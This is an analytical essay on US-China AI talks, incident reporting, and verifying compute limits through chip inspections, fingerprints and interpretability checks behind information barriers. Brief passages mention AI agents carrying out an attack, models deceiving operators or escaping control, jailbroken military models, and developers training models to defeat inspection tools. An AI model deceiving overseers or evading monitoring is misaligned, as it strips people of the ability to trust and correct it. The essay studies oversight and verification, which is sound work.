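When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither measure limits what either country may build. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

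Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, was more ambitious in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two governments.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should never take major military action on its own. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination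 against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention a military agreement or any exchange of testing methods.

According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations. But on the day of their meeting, he told the other leaders at the summit that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

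The incident channel is the most concrete result, but much of it is still undecided. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports.

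The channel also depends on companies knowing what their systems are doing. After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, OpenAI took four days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. If such agents had shut down a hospital in Shanghai, the American government could have spent those days truthfully denying any knowledge of the attack. Better monitoring would make the channel faster.

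Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. Chinese leaders would urgently want to know whether an accident or a deliberate attack had hit the hospital. Records of the agents' actions, and perhaps readings of their activations, could help show that nobody had ordered the attack, but only if the Chinese government could check that the evidence was genuine.

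### The Chinese position

Chinese officials now talk about AI safety more readily than their delegation did in Geneva. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that the two leaders had agreed to use the dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. The Qiushi article in November went much further and warned about AI that develops its own goals.

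The Chinese government still objects to American chip controls. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, and that two Chinese ministries voiced opposition. Xi had argued in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He wants countries to cooperate on open-source AI and to help developing nations build their own capabilities. For the Chinese government, then, cooperation on AI includes access to the technology, while American officials would rather discuss the dangers separately.

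Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. The Los Angeles Times describes a related American worry that Beijing will claim to be behind to win concessions, as some in Washington think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with links to China's security ministry, has proposed that China and the United States agree on shared terms for AI risks. The two countries do not even share a name for the technology. The White House said both leaders would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while Chinese accounts still say "AI". Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly than the White House does. An official who received a warning about a "super intelligence incident" could not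 tell from the name whether it concerned a faulty chatbot or a system escaping control.

### What a limit would have to check

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. A limit on training or deployment would need more verification than an incident channel, which can work with little because each side chooses what to report.

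Nuclear testing shows how science can affect which treaties diplomats can sign. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to tell these tests from earthquakes.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits training by the number of calculations a run uses, because inspectors can measure that before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The number of chips a developer needs is

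chips = calculations / (chip speed × share of that speed achieved × time)

If a chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and the developer achieves 40% of that, a 90-day run of 10²⁵ calculations needs about 3,200 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site draws about 4.5 megawatts, which makes it hard to distinguish from an ordinary data centre. A run a hundred times larger needs about 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts. Satellite images and electricity records would almost certainly reveal a site of that size, although a developer might split the work between several smaller ones.

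Different rules would need different checks.

| Rule | What inspectors would check | How a country might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Where the chips are and how much work they do on one model | Hidden chips, or a run split between sites |
| No training of new models | Whether chips are training a model or only running one | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| No use of models above some capability | Which model each data centre is running | Swapping models between inspections |
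| No dangerous research | Staff, experiments and records | Work on paper or on a few chips |

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check AI training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights but changes completely if they change. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the recorded training in a data centre both sides trusted to see whether the fingerprints matched.

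Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a country misuses a share f of its declared chips, and inspectors check n at random, their chance of finding at least one misused chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a country misuses 1% of its chips, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip. Gan's model of an agreement between two countries requires even less detection, at most about 0.056 expected discoveries a month. Six checks a month would provide that if each check reliably exposed a misused chip.

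Undeclared chips are a much harder problem because checks at declared sites won't find them. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, since very few factories can make the most advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to trace. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would contain about 60,000 chips, nearly twice as many as a run of 10²⁶ calculations needs.

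Inspectors also have to tell what the declared chips are doing. Training a large model has usually required thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' questions. An agreement could limit training by restricting the connections between groups of chips. But reinforcement learning spends much of its computing power on generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. As developers rely on it more, it becomes harder to tell from outside whether chips are training a model or running one.

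Better methods also weaken a fixed limit on calculations. Suppose developers need half as many calculations each year to reach the same capability. After three years, a run of 10²⁵ calculations would produce a model that once required eight times as many. The limit would have to keep falling, or the agreement would have to restrict research. Scher and colleagues propose such restrictions, including on research that would make the agreement harder to verify. These restrictions may be the hardest to check, because inspectors can't detect a new idea from satellite pictures or electricity bills.

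### Looking inside a rival's model

Counting chips and calculations cannot show what a model has learned to do. Interpretability might help, for example by showing whether a model represents plans to deceive its operators. But inspecting a model this way requires its weights, and no government will readily give a rival the weights of its best model.

Arms controllers have faced a similar problem with warheads. From 1996, American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency experts worked on measuring weapons material behind an "information barrier". A device would examine the material and show only whether it passed, so inspectors would learn nothing about the weapon's design. The work ended in 2002, before the countries had put the method into practice.

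A similar arrangement for AI might use a sealed computer that both sides had examined. The developer would load its model, the inspectors would load their interpretability tool, and the computer would output only yes-or-no answers. A thousand answers contain at most 1,000 bits, while a model with a trillion eight-bit weights contains 8 trillion. So the inspectors could not steal the model this way, although even one answer might be sensitive if it revealed a military ability.

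Inspectors would have to build their tool inside the sealed computer, because a direction that represents deception in one model does not represent it in another. This may be practical for some tools, since Nanda built a working J-lens from ten short prompts. Inspectors would also need to compare fingerprints to confirm that the model they examined was the one in use.

The harder problem is that the developer must examine the inspectors' tool to be sure it will not leak the weights, but a developer that knows how the tool works can train its model to pass. The two sides could solve this by having the developer hand over the fingerprint of its finished model before the inspectors reveal their tool. The developer could not then change the model unnoticed. Each tool would work only once, because the developer could train its next model to defeat it, so inspectors would need a steady supply of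 new methods.

Current tools cannot rule out problems in a model, as the audits of Mythos Preview showed. Inspecting a model's internals could give the parties to an agreement another source of warnings, but for now counting chips is a better basis for a limit.

### What rivals can share

Governments could develop many of these tools together. Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider whether joint work on a subject would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for such work.

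Verification is a sensible choice because it does little to make models more capable, and because each country will trust equipment more if its own engineers helped to design it. Protocols, such as agreed steps for testing a model or reporting an incident, can be useful without revealing how anyone trains a model. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices is mostly of this kind. But governments would have to be careful about sharing the tests themselves. A test of whether a model will help with biological weapons may contain dangerous details, and a developer that has the questions can train its model to pass.

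The *Singapore Consensus*, a list of safety research priorities that scientists from the United States, China and other countries drew up in 2025, also identifies room for rivals to cooperate. It compares AI developers to competing aircraft makers, which share safety information because an accident harms them all and the information gives nobody much of an advantage. Interpretability is on the list, but that doesn't mean all interpretability research is safe to share.

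By Bucknall and colleagues' criteria, interpretability seems moderately risky for rivals to share. General methods are fairly safe to share, and researchers already publish them. Nanda tested Anthropic's J-lens on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so an American company's safety method reached a Chinese model without any agreement between governments. Readings from a company's best private model are more sensitive, because they could show a rival how that model works and how to improve the rival's own. Rivals could therefore share tools and test them on open-weight models, while each examines its own private models.

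Publishing safety methods would help even without a treaty. In Gan's two-country model, the follower learns about safety more slowly than the leader. Published methods would help it catch up, although it might not use them.

### How competition pays for interpretability

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, includes a section on investing in interpretability as part of its strategy for beating China. It describes the opacity of advanced AI as an obstacle to using it in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

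The memo from the Federation of American Scientists makes the same connection and describes ways to pay for the research. It proposes making interpretability a priority in the government's research strategy, so that agencies ask Congress for money to support it. The agencies could then offer grants, prizes and tax credits, or promise in advance to buy tools that work. The memo focuses on research that companies may neglect because it has no quick commercial return.

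It also suggests agreements between government agencies, AI companies and interpretability researchers. Security experts would attack a system meant for a sensitive task, and the researchers would look inside it to explain and repair the weaknesses the experts found. Agencies know things about weapons and intelligence that companies don't, so they can find faults that an ordinary test would miss.

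An agency could apply the memo's preference for interpretable systems when it compares prices. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $11 million. If the agency adds $2 million to the opaque system's cost to reflect the risk of unexplained failures, the interpretable one becomes cheaper. The agency would need a defensible way to set the $2 million figure, and nobody has one yet.

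Armed forces have their own reasons to want systems they can explain. A model may give advice based on an alliance that no longer exists, repeat secrets from its training data, or follow instructions from an enemy who has jailbroken it. In 2021 a US national commission warned that if AI systems were unpredictable, "operators will not use them" and Congress would not fund them. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, require staff to have an appropriate understanding of the systems they work with and to be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways.

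The agreement Bessent described would increase this demand if both countries took it seriously. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation without knowing the reasons for it has only a formal role in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. He also said China's armed forces have tried to use AI to act faster than their opponents. An officer with thirty seconds to decide can't use an explanation that takes two minutes to read, so military users need explanations that are short as well as accurate.

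The Action Plan set no budget for the DARPA programme, and it is unclear how much funding the plan has led to. Britain's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners that included Canada's AI safety institute and several companies. The project's fund began with £15 million for many kinds of alignment research, including interpretability. American private investment in AI that year was roughly 14,000 times that amount. So far, governments seem more willing to say that they need to understand AI than to fund the research.

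### How each link can fail

Evidence of danger can encourage a race as well as talks. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bessent praised it as a step that would keep America ahead of China, according to the Miami Herald. In May, The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that he thought there would be no talks if China were leading. Remler says Mythos Preview impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent still described America's lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

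Verification tools may not be ready when they are needed. Engineers may need years to design chips that record their computations and resist tampering, and factories would then have to replace or modify millions of older ones. If a disaster persuades both leaders to stop within a month, they will have to rely on whatever tools exist by then. So one of the more useful things researchers can do for diplomacy is to build the tools before anyone has agreed to use them. But a poor tool could be worse than none if it led the more careful country to slow down while the other cheated.

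Cooperation between scientists can end for reasons unrelated to their work. The Shenzhen meeting took place amid a spying scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive had just lost his job. After a scandal like that, an American laboratory may decide that even harmless contact with Chinese researchers is too risky. But if scientists share too freely, one serious leak could discredit the safe projects along with the careless one.

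Military funding can also lead to the wrong kind of understanding. An armed force mainly wants to know whether it can use a system, and may have little interest in research that gives it reasons to stop. It may also keep the most important findings secret, even from its own country's AI companies. And explanations can be convincing but wrong. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 5% of cases and officers catch half of these mistakes, so mistakes reach the battlefield in 2.5% of cases. If convincing explanations make the system seem easier to understand, and the officers become less suspicious and catch only a quarter of the mistakes, that figure rises to 3.75%.
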